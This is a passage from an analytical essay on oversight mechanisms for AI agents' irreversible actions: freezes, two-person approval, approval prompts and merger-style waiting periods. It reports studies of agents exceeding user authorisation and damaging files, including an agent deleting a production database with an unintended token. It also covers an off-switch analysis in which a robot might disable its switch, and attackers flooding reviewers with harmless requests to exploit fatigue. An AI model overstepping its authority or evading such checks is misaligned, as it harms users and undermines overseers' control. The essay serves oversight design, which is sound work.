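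The result depends on two assumptions, that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants and that the human's decision tracks it. If the robot is certain, it will defer only to a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the passenger a big red button. For humans who make mistakes, they derive the advantage of waiting, Δ, when the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

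Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is attractive when the robot is unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones, but not when the robot has strong evidence and the human overrules it more or less at random. A robot that doubts more than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve this by making robots as unsure as possible.

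*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of human error, which it calls typically unrealistic. It finds that for any beliefs and any kind of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers players who see only part of the situation. This is closer to the customer records case, where the agent may have read the access logs and the colleague may know about an invoice run that appears in no log. The original game also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

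For the design of a freeze, the game's largest omission is that waiting does no harm, so it has no counterpart to D. The person at the switch also has the final word in the game, whereas someone who objects to a pending action only triggers a review, which favours the freeze. Colleagues who are wrong in nearly nine objections out of ten shouldn't have the final word, but their objections can still be a good way to trigger a review if the reviewer is competent. A harness can also impose the freeze regardless of the model's incentives.

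### When waiting does the damage

Waiting can do permanent damage, unlike in the cases so far, where it was the safe choice and had a modest daily cost. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in the company's web server and an agent is about to install the patch that closes it. An engineer objects that the patch will break the payment system. If she is right, the outage will cost $20,000. Each hour without the patch carries a 2 per cent chance of a break-in that would expose customer data and cost $1 million, so D is $20,000 an hour.

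The threshold for a one-hour freeze is then 50 per cent. If her objection is as reliable as those in the records example, where p is 10.8 per cent, a freeze is worthwhile only if the reviewer can answer within about seven minutes.

The OECD chapter describes the same tradeoff in climate policy. Postponing action on global warming avoids spending money that can't be recovered if the danger proves smaller than feared, but the warming continues in the meantime, and it is irreversible too. The analyst has to count the damage from waiting along with the benefit of learning. The formula can stay the same as long as D includes the permanent losses. Irreversible harm can happen while an action is suspended, as well as from the action itself.

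The company may have a better choice than freezing the patch or installing it. Bray (2026) points out in *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* that the harm an order does depends on its scope, so a judge has many possible injunctions to consider. The company could cut the server off from outside traffic while somebody tests the patch on a copy. It would lose some sales, but it would avoid both the break-in and a broken payment system in the meantime. If no such measure is available and nobody can review the objection in seven minutes, the patch should go ahead through an override, or under an exemption that the company wrote into the rule beforehand.

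### How often agents exceed their instructions

The 1 per cent rate of wrong deletions in the records example is invented. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a related problem and found that agents went beyond what their users had authorised in 19.2 per cent of test runs.

The study built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. Each task specified the user's instruction, what would count as finishing it, and which specific actions lay outside it. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there from the user's account. Four models ran every task, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment left the unauthorised action possible, and a simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. An AI judge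 decided whether the agent had overstepped, and it agreed with a human on 97 of the 100 runs that the human also checked.

Agents overstepped in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, depending on the combination of model, effort and harness (24 in all). More reasoning made almost no difference. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for those that did not. The agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference.

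The 19.2 per cent figure is a poor estimate of a company's share of wrong deletions. The tasks were built from known failures, and the public cases behind them may reflect what people report more than what agents usually do. The figure also counts whole runs, each of which can contain many actions. Overstepping often does no damage, and 36.6 per cent of the violations came from tasks in which the unauthorised action caused no direct harm to safety or privacy.

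One comparison in the study is still useful for setting the threshold. Zhang and colleagues built 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action would do direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when it would and 20.8 per cent when it wouldn't, which is not a statistically significant difference. A company therefore can't count on p falling as H rises, even though a careful human employee would presumably slow down before destroying something valuable.

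The next table shows how much the unknown base rate matters. It keeps the assumption that colleagues object to 60 per cent of wrong deletions and 5 per cent of right ones, and includes a base rate of 19.2 per cent only as a high value.

| Share of deletions that are wrong | p after an objection | One-day freeze without a backup (H = $200,000) | One-day freeze with a backup (H = $2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
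| 0.1% | 1.2% | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| 1% | 10.8% | Pays | Doesn't pay |
| 5% | 38.7% | Pays | Pays |
| 19.2% | 74.0% | Pays | Pays |

Without a backup, the freeze is worthwhile if at least one in about 4,800 deletions is wrong. With a backup, the threshold rises to about one in 49, and few companies will know their agents well enough to say whether their error rate is that high.

### Why a fixed rule can beat case-by-case weighing

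A company could have someone estimate p, H and D for each objection and freeze the action only if the estimates justify it. But the agent keeps working while that person decides, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The decision will often come too late unless the harness holds the action in the meantime, which is in effect an automatic freeze.

The estimates would also be rough. Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, notes that courts are usually as unsure about the harms as about who will win, so a judge can't make up for an uncertain prediction of the outcome with an equally uncertain estimate of the losses. The legal scholar Douglas Laycock, whom Bray quotes at length, argues that these quantities are ranges of possible developments with no single value even in theory, and that judges do better with rough categories such as severe harm, some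 harm and no harm. Linda Mullenix's *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* (1987) rejects the whole exercise and calls Posner's project "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner had written that he did not intend the formula as a "quantitative straitjacket".

For unrecoverable deletions, having only rough estimates is a reason to use the fixed rule, because the answer is the same across almost the whole plausible range of p. Freezing all 555 contested deletions for a day costs $247,500 in needless delay. Someone who could pick out the 60 correct objections at a glance would save that money, but if they let through two of the wrong deletions, the company would lose $400,000. A reviewer under the fixed rule can make the same mistake, but has a day to investigate instead of a minute.

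A hurried judgement can also be hard to revise. Bray warns that judges who announce an early view of a case tend to stick to it, and he recommends that they settle for a good-enough decision rather than look for every possible harm. An automatic freeze requires no early view because it begins before anyone has said who is right.

The argument is much weaker for deletions with a backup, where a one-day freeze on every objection would lose money at a 1 per cent base rate, and it fails for the security patch. A fixed rule therefore has to distinguish between classes of action. Somebody still has to weigh H against D, but only once for each class, in advance, when there is time to ask billing what the records are worth. If the harness puts an action in the wrong class, the rule will produce the wrong result every time that action comes up.

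Weighing each case individually becomes more useful once the freeze has begun. Bray would like courts to issue more time-limited orders and to revisit their predictions as evidence comes in. For the customer records, the harness could freeze the deletion automatically for one day and require the reviewer to give a reason for a second. By then the reviewer should have seen the access logs and can judge this deletion itself instead of relying on how often colleagues are right.

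## Consent before acting: two-person rules and approval prompts

If a wrong deletion would cost the company more than about $118,000, even deletions nobody objects to are risky enough to need a check. A consent rule provides that check by making the agent wait for a named person's approval, even if everyone is on holiday. But the rule doesn't help if that person approves a wrong deletion, as people who answer approval requests all day often do.

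### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US Air Force designates zones around its nuclear weapons where every task requires a team of at least two people. Each member must have passed a reliability screening and finished the safety training. Each must also know the safety rules for the task, be assigned to perform it, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team.

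Under the two-person rule, a team member who sees a wrong act must take "immediate, positive steps" to stop it. The rule therefore also creates something close to an automatic freeze, because either person can halt the work before a superior has judged who is right. The Air Force counts it as a violation if someone alone in the zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touched nothing. The emergency exception doesn't cover war exercises, which keeps crews from practising bypassing the rule.

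Equipment enforces part of the two-person rule. Launching from a missile silo takes two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in time, according to *Two-man rule*, on the website The President and the Bomb. The crew also needs a code from outside. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook, ranks the two-person rule as the most important part of procedural security, but the President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The second person is there to catch a mistake or rogue act by the first and has no say in that decision.

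A harness can easily enforce a two-person rule if it alone has the database password and runs the deletion only after two approvals. It is harder to ensure that the approvers are qualified to judge the deletion, and a second approval adds little if neither of them knows which databases billing uses.

### Bank payments and biometric matches

Companies commonly put bank payments under dual control, where one employee enters the payment and a second, with a separate login, releases it. The second employee often sees little more than the payee, the amount and an invoice. Dual control therefore stops a lone thief more reliably than an error already in the invoice.

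Under a two-person rule, an agent can take the first employee's place and leave the release to a person. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data without approval and requiring one reviewer for low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several reviewers, and an unanswered request should normally block the action.

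The EU AI Act will impose a two-person rule on remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of camera footage. Under Article 14(5), as consolidated in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not bind some of the most likely users.

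Article 14(5) does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set 2 December 2027 as the date for these systems. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify the match "separately" but doesn't specify whether the second may see the first one's answer. Whether the second person sees it largely determines how much their check adds.

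### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose two approvers each miss 20 per cent of wrong deletions, and their misses are unrelated. Of 100 wrong deletions, 20 get past the first approver and 4 of those get past the second, so together they miss 4 per cent.

Now suppose the second approver simply copies the first one's answer in a share c of cases and checks properly in the rest. With m as the miss rate of a proper check,

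joint miss rate = m × [c + (1 − c) × m]

If the second approver copies the first one's decision half the time, 12 per cent of wrong deletions get through. If the second approver copies 90 per cent of the time, 18.4 per cent get through. If the second approver always copies, the company still pays for two approvers, but 20 per cent get through, the same as with one.

Approvers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. If both check an inventory that wrongly lists the customer database as retired, both will approve its deletion. It would be better for one to check the inventory and the other to ask the billing team. Nuclear weapon designers follow similar reasoning. According to the Department of Defense, a weapon typically has two safety switches that respond to different signals, so that a flaw in one leaves the other working.

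Having a partner can also make people careless. If each approver relies on the other and misses 45 per cent of wrong deletions, the pair will miss about 20 per cent even if their misses are unrelated, which is no better than one careful person. Requiring two approvals also blocks more sound actions. If each approver wrongly refuses 5 per cent of sound deletions, and their refusals are unrelated, the pair will block 9.75 per cent of them.

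### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem, because many require two nurses to check a child's medicine before giving it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The nurses did the required double-checks more than 90 per cent of the time, but the systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that only about 1 per cent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or actions had influenced the second.

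"Primed" double-checks by two nurses did not measurably reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, which Westbrook and colleagues calculated as 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

In the same study, however, Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors when nurses did a double-check that the hospital didn't require. Nurses may check more attentively when they choose to, perhaps because something looked odd. But the study was observational, so nurses may also have made these extra checks on quieter shifts, when they would have made fewer errors anyway.

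*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison in which the error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The researchers doubted that this 29 per cent drop mattered clinically. If the second nurse had independently caught 80 per cent of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers are better than one, partly because most studies never established whether the checks were independent.

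Nurses have understandable reasons for not repeating the whole check. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers who spent time on children's wards describe staff who lacked time for a full second check and thought it unnecessary for familiar medicines. One nurse said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse check the prepared dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's check. An approver could likewise read the database's access log before the storage agent's explanation of why nobody uses the database.

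### What happens at an approval prompt

An approval prompt is also a double-check, with the agent as the first checker and the approver as the second. The approver is usually heavily primed, because they see the command the agent has chosen and often nothing else. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of these designs, most prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, and some show only the question "Allow this action?"

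Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) has the most data on how people respond to approval requests. Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented.

The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of an agent's commands if 99 per cent were fine. The software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) watched agents more or less closely depending on the risk and their trust in the agent, but also on time and fatigue. An approval doesn't show which of these affected the review. The figure for plans isn't quite comparable, because rejecting a plan can be a way to ask for changes.

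To separate attention from habit, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. Anthropic's automated check, the second AI model behind auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

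Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table were calculated by subtraction.

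| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automated check allowed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of these commands. They caught 6, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding a tester after the check would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

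These results warrant caution. Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check, and published the figures to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers worked in an artificial project, so losing a database would not have harmed them, and people guarding their own data may well check commands more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the experiment, and a check that blocks everything would score 100 per cent. It also doesn't say whether it assigned the timing of the dangerous prompt at random, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect which testers got through 50 prompts.

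Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

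Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips nearly all of them, and almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules permit practically any command.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, whatever code the script contains.

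### Experiments outside Anthropic

Other researchers have found that people are much better at refusing unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers were, though still far from reliable. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

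The volunteers saw one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

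Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action let through 40 per cent of those 7. Twelve of the 34 allowed the agent to permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. Some approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which a person may welcome when asked.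 Excluding the phone call, participants let through 32 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

A second group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it 67 per cent of the time. The most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw no such prompts. This explains part of the difference between the groups, but not all of it, because 60 per cent of actions beyond the task still went ahead across the whole second group. Yan assigned the last participants to this group without randomising, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result doesn't support the idea that people are more careful about actions they have said they want to be asked about.

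Neither study reproduces the conditions that make approval prompts tedious. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They also made only 12 or 18 decisions each. In ordinary work, a dangerous request might come once in several hundred prompts. Anthropic's experiment is closer to ordinary work because each session contained a single dangerous command. This may explain much of the gap between its 13.6 per cent and the 45 to 60 per cent of bad requests that people refused under simple approval in the other two studies.

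### Approval without consent

People may not object because they agree, or because they never heard of the action or didn't understand it. A consent rule is supposed to remove this ambiguity by requiring a positive answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major agent platforms as converging on this approach, with the agent resuming only after an explicit, recorded decision. But a recorded click may still provide very little information.

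Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's commands are dangerous, and the approver lets through 86.4 per cent of those, like Anthropic's testers, and 97 per cent of the harmless ones. After an approval, the chance that the command is dangerous is

0.01 × 0.864 / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.9 per cent

The approval has lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. In the invented customer records example, silence from colleagues lowered it to 0.42 per cent. The comparison shows that silence from attentive colleagues can be better evidence than approval from someone who clicks without paying attention. If the colleagues never heard about the deletion, their silence leaves the risk at 1 per cent.

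Consent is useful only if the approver knows what will happen as a result. A person who agrees to send a file to the auditor hasn't agreed to disclose the invoice rows inside it. The approval also has to cover the action that runs, so Hossain and colleagues tie approval to the action's exact inputs and require a new check if those inputs change.

Software can misread consent too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the company's automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

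One person's consent also can't stand in for another's. If the head of the data team approves the deletion with full knowledge of the facts, billing still hasn't agreed to lose its records. The approval establishes whether the data team wants the deletion, but not what should happen when billing objects.

### When a consent rule is worth its cost

Let q be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, r the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, and H the loss from each wrong action that goes ahead. Asking for approval saves an average of qrH per action. For deletions without a backup, if q is 1 per cent and H is $200,000, an approver as inattentive as Anthropic's testers saves $272 per deletion. If the approver catches only 5 per cent of wrong deletions, the rate seen after 50 prompts, the saving is still $100, well worth half a minute of somebody's time.

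If the approver takes a day to respond and the delay costs $500, the rule saves money only if they catch at least about a quarter of the wrong deletions. With a good backup and H at $2,000, even a perfect approver saves only $20 per deletion, so waiting a day isn't worthwhile.

The catch rate also depends on how often the harness requests approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that past some point additional requests make the outcome less safe. This result comes from a model rather than from observing people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. If approvers catch 17 per cent of the dangerous actions they review when requests are occasional, but only 5 per cent when requests are constant, a harness that requests approval selectively catches more overall as long as its requests include at least 30 per cent of the dangerous actions.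 Even a mediocre method of sorting actions should achieve that. Attackers could exploit reviewer fatigue by making an agent flood its user with harmless requests first, a tactic that Google DeepMind researchers anticipate, according to the *Singapore Consensus*.

Approving a whole plan also saves attention, and people evidently do push back on plans. But it wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the agent decided on the deletion partway through a routine task, and a plan probably wouldn't have mentioned it. A company that relies on plans still needs a separate prompt for irreversible steps the plan didn't mention.

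A company can measure r. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If the head of the data team approves three fake deletions in a row, the company has learned that its consent rule mostly just delays deletions.

Requiring approval before acting works best when irreversible actions are rare and high-stakes and a qualified approver has time to examine each one, as with deleting a production database. It works less well for customer emails, because a busy agent may send hundreds a day and reviewing them all would exhaust the approver. For most of those emails, a short delay in which somebody can object is probably better.

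## Waiting periods before an action: the merger review model

A standstill period delays every action of a given kind, even if nobody objects. It might last an hour for an email and a day for a database deletion. American competition authorities have applied this rule to mergers for almost fifty years, because two firms are hard to separate once they have combined their staff, factories and customers.

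### Merger review in the United States

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify both the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which starts a 30-day wait. Deals below a minimum size are exempt. Since February 2026, that minimum has been $133.9 million and filing fees have ranged from $35,000 to $2.46 million, according to *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein.

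The wait is only 15 days for a bankruptcy sale or a cash offer to a company's shareholders, and the agencies can end it early if they see no problem. A demand for more information, called a "second request", extends the wait until both companies have substantially complied, and usually for another 30 days after that. An agency can impose this delay on its own authority, but if it still objects after the wait, it needs a court order to block the merger.

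The FTC and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* covers 1,944 deals in which the agencies could have issued a second request, which would have extended the waiting period. They opened an initial investigation into 189 of them and issued 41 second requests, so about 98 per cent of the deals needed only the first, short wait. That year the agencies took action against 16 deals that companies had reported under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act.

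If those 16 were the only harmful mergers, about 0.8 per cent of the deals were harmful. By the inequality used earlier for deletions, making every deal wait is worthwhile if a harmful merger does at least 120 times as much damage as a month's delay does to a sound one. That seems plausible, because companies often need the month anyway to arrange financing or hold a shareholder vote. The figure of 16 is only a rough guide to the number of harmful mergers. The agencies can be wrong, and a court decided they were wrong about one medical coatings deal that year. The prospect of review may also have deterred other bad deals.

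In February 2021 the agencies suspended early termination of the waiting period, and they restored it four years later, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back*. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, companies requested early termination in 2,983 deals and the agencies granted it in eight. The agencies issued only 143 second requests in those years, so roughly 2,800 deals waited the full period even though the agencies did not ask for more information. In 2025 they granted 265 of 911 requests, or 29 per cent, still well below the 73 per cent granted in 2019.

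### Why Congress introduced the wait

Before 1976, the government often challenged mergers that had already happened. The best-known case began when El Paso Natural Gas, the only out-of-state supplier of natural gas to California, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which wanted to sell gas there too. According to a speech by Baer (1996), then head of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, the Justice Department sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the company "without delay". The separation took another ten years. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million a year from the illegal purchase while it kept the company.

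Once the companies had merged, they profited from every month of litigation, so they had good reason to prolong it. Some closed their deals quickly and quietly, in what were known as "midnight mergers". Baer cites a count in which the government asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50 of 167 merger challenges between 1956 and 1971. He infers that it had found out about most of the others too late, although it may have had other reasons for not asking.

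The FTC had tried a notification programme without a waiting period in 1969. It learned of some mergers in advance, but nothing stopped the companies from closing while its staff were still gathering information. The 1976 Act gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the second waiting period starts only when they have handed over what the agency asked for. Baer says the agencies now get cooperation that they rarely see after a merger has closed. He was defending a programme he helped to run, but the same incentive exists in the storage example. The team that wants the space has good reason to answer billing's questions quickly before the deletion, but little reason to help with the restore afterwards.

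In his thesis, *The Effectiveness of Relief Decrees in Antimerger Cases* (1967), the economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 cases that the government had filed by 1960 and had won or settled by the end of 1964. The thesis was the basis for his article *The Antimerger Law* (1969). To judge how well separation worked, he asked whether the acquired business was independent again and able to survive.

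| Elzinga's rating | Cases | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 6 | The acquired firm was independent and viable again, or the merger had been stopped in time |
| Sufficient | 4 | The business survived, but under a less suitable owner, such as a small competitor or a very large conglomerate |
| Deficient | 8 | The remedy had a serious gap, such as the sale of only some of the acquired firms |
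| Unsuccessful | 21 | There was no real separation, or the business went to a major competitor or could not survive |

About three-quarters of the remedies therefore fell in the bottom two groups. Where the government obtained some separation, it came an average of five and a half years after the acquisition. Elzinga also made a stricter ranking, which marked down any separation that took three years or more. Only four cases stayed in the top two groups, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before the companies completed it.

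The ratings depend on Elzinga's own view of what counts as a good owner, and he left out cases with too little data. His study can't show how well a waiting period works, because none existed yet. But it shows that winning a case seldom restored the earlier market, which is the reason to hold an action back while someone checks it.

### Stricter rules in Brussels, looser ones in London

Under Article 7 of the EU Merger Regulation, companies may not carry out a merger above certain turnover thresholds until the European Commission has cleared it. This is closer to a consent rule than the American one is, because the Commission can prohibit a merger without going to court. It must decide within 25 working days, or 35 in some cases, whether to open an in-depth investigation, which it does for only a few per cent of deals. An investigation normally takes another 90 working days and can last up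 to 125. If the Commission misses a deadline, the merger counts as cleared, so the Commission cannot block a deal by failing to decide.

Companies can ask for a derogation, which is permission to go ahead before clearance. The Commission then weighs the damage that waiting would do to the companies or to others against the threat to competition. In June 2017, Santander took over the failing Spanish bank Banco Popular at once, because Banco Popular might not have opened the next morning and could not wait even 25 working days for clearance. The Commission cleared the merger two months later.

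In the United Kingdom, most companies don't have to notify the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) of a merger and may close it whenever they like. The CMA looks for mergers that concern it and can order the companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates. It can do this on suspicion, before it has judged whether the merger is harmful. The order works much like an automatic freeze that only the reviewer can trigger.

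| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies notify? | Yes, above a size threshold | Yes, above turnover thresholds | Usually not |
| First review | 30 days | 25 working days | 40 working days |
| When may they close? | When the wait ends, unless a court intervenes | When the Commission clears the deal or misses its deadline | Usually at any time, but the CMA can order them to stay separate |

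The British approach lets harmless deals close without waiting, but companies that close without asking take a risk. Facebook, now Meta, bought the animated-image library Giphy in 2020, and the CMA ordered it to keep the business separate and later to sell it. Meta sold Giphy in 2023 for $53 million, a fraction of what it had paid. Meta could still sell Giphy because changing a company's owner and merging its operations are separate steps, often months apart, and only the second is very hard to undo. Deleting a database usually has no such gap unless the company builds one in, for example by delaying the permanent deletion. An agent system without that gap needs the American or European approach, where the wait comes before the action.

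### Fines for acting early

A waiting period also needs a penalty for ignoring it. In the United States, companies that close a deal or take control before the waiting period ends are liable for up to $53,088 a day. In one case, the oil producer EP Energy let its buyers run significant parts of its daily business before the $1.4 billion sale had closed. The three companies involved agreed to pay $5.6 million, or 0.4 per cent of the price. A buyer who expects to gain more than the fine by starting early might treat it as a cost of the deal.

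The Commission can impose much larger fines, up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2018 it fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million over its purchase of PT Portugal. Altice had secured a veto over some of PT Portugal's ordinary business decisions, and had intervened in a marketing campaign, before it was allowed to. The Commission had by then approved the merger, subject to conditions, so the fine was only for acting too early. Two appeals reduced the total to about €115.2 million. Without such fines, every company that felt sure of approval, even wrongly, would have a reason to start early.

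Companies also need to know in advance whether the wait applies to them. In 2023, the Commission fined the gene-sequencing company Illumina €432 million for closing a deal during its review. The Commission withdrew the fine a year later, after the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it had never had jurisdiction over the deal, which was too small to meet the usual thresholds.

Fines won't deter an AI model, so an agent's harness has to make early action impossible, for instance by withholding the database password until the wait is over. Penalties still make sense for people, because a developer who is tired of waiting may give the agent a second password, similar to the token that the agent at PocketOS found and that nobody had meant it to use.

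### A queue for an agent's irreversible actions

Under the merger model, an agent's irreversible actions would wait in a queue. When the storage agent proposes to delete the 40,000 customer records, the harness holds the command, posts a notice of what it will delete and when, and lets the agent continue other work. If nobody objects within, say, four hours, the harness checks that nothing important has changed and runs the command. An objection extends the wait while a reviewer investigates. If billing confirms before the wait ends that it doesn't use the records, the harness can release the deletion at once, as the American agencies do when they grant early termination of a merger's waiting period.

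Only actions that could do serious damage should enter the queue. With the invented costs used earlier, a one-day freeze isn't worthwhile if the possible loss is below about $4,100, even when someone contests the deletion, so there is little point in announcing a deletion that small. The threshold has to count related actions together. Otherwise an agent that deletes the records in 400 batches of 100 may never reach it, even if no one meant to avoid the queue. Merger rules have the same weakness. Baer says they are so complicated partly because companies could otherwise avoid filing by restructuring a deal.

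How long the first wait should be depends mostly on how quickly people read the notice. Let w be the chance that a colleague who would object sees it in time. With the earlier figures for deletions without a backup, the queue prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $200,000 × w, or $1,200 × w, per deletion. Needless one-day freezes cost about $25 × w, which leaves

benefit per deletion ≈ $1,175 × w

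At $500 a day, a four-hour wait costs about $83 and is worthwhile if w is above 7 per cent. A full day costs $500 and is worthwhile only if w is above 43 per cent. Each extra hour is worth adding if it raises w by at least 1.8 percentage points. An hour at three in the morning probably won't raise it that much, so the wait should be measured in working hours, as the Commission's is in working days. With a good backup, the queue loses money at any length, because even the freezes it leads to cost more than they save.

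The notice also has to contain enough for a colleague to spot a problem. American agencies introduced a longer merger form in February 2025 so they could screen deals within the first 30 days, but a federal court struck it down a year later. The agencies went back to accepting the old form, which they consider inadequate, while they appeal. Filling in a longer form costs companies money, whereas an agent can write a detailed notice in seconds. But the agent may be wrong about what the reader needs to know. The storage agent thinks nobody uses the database, so the harness should attach the access logs itself.

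### Where the comparison breaks down

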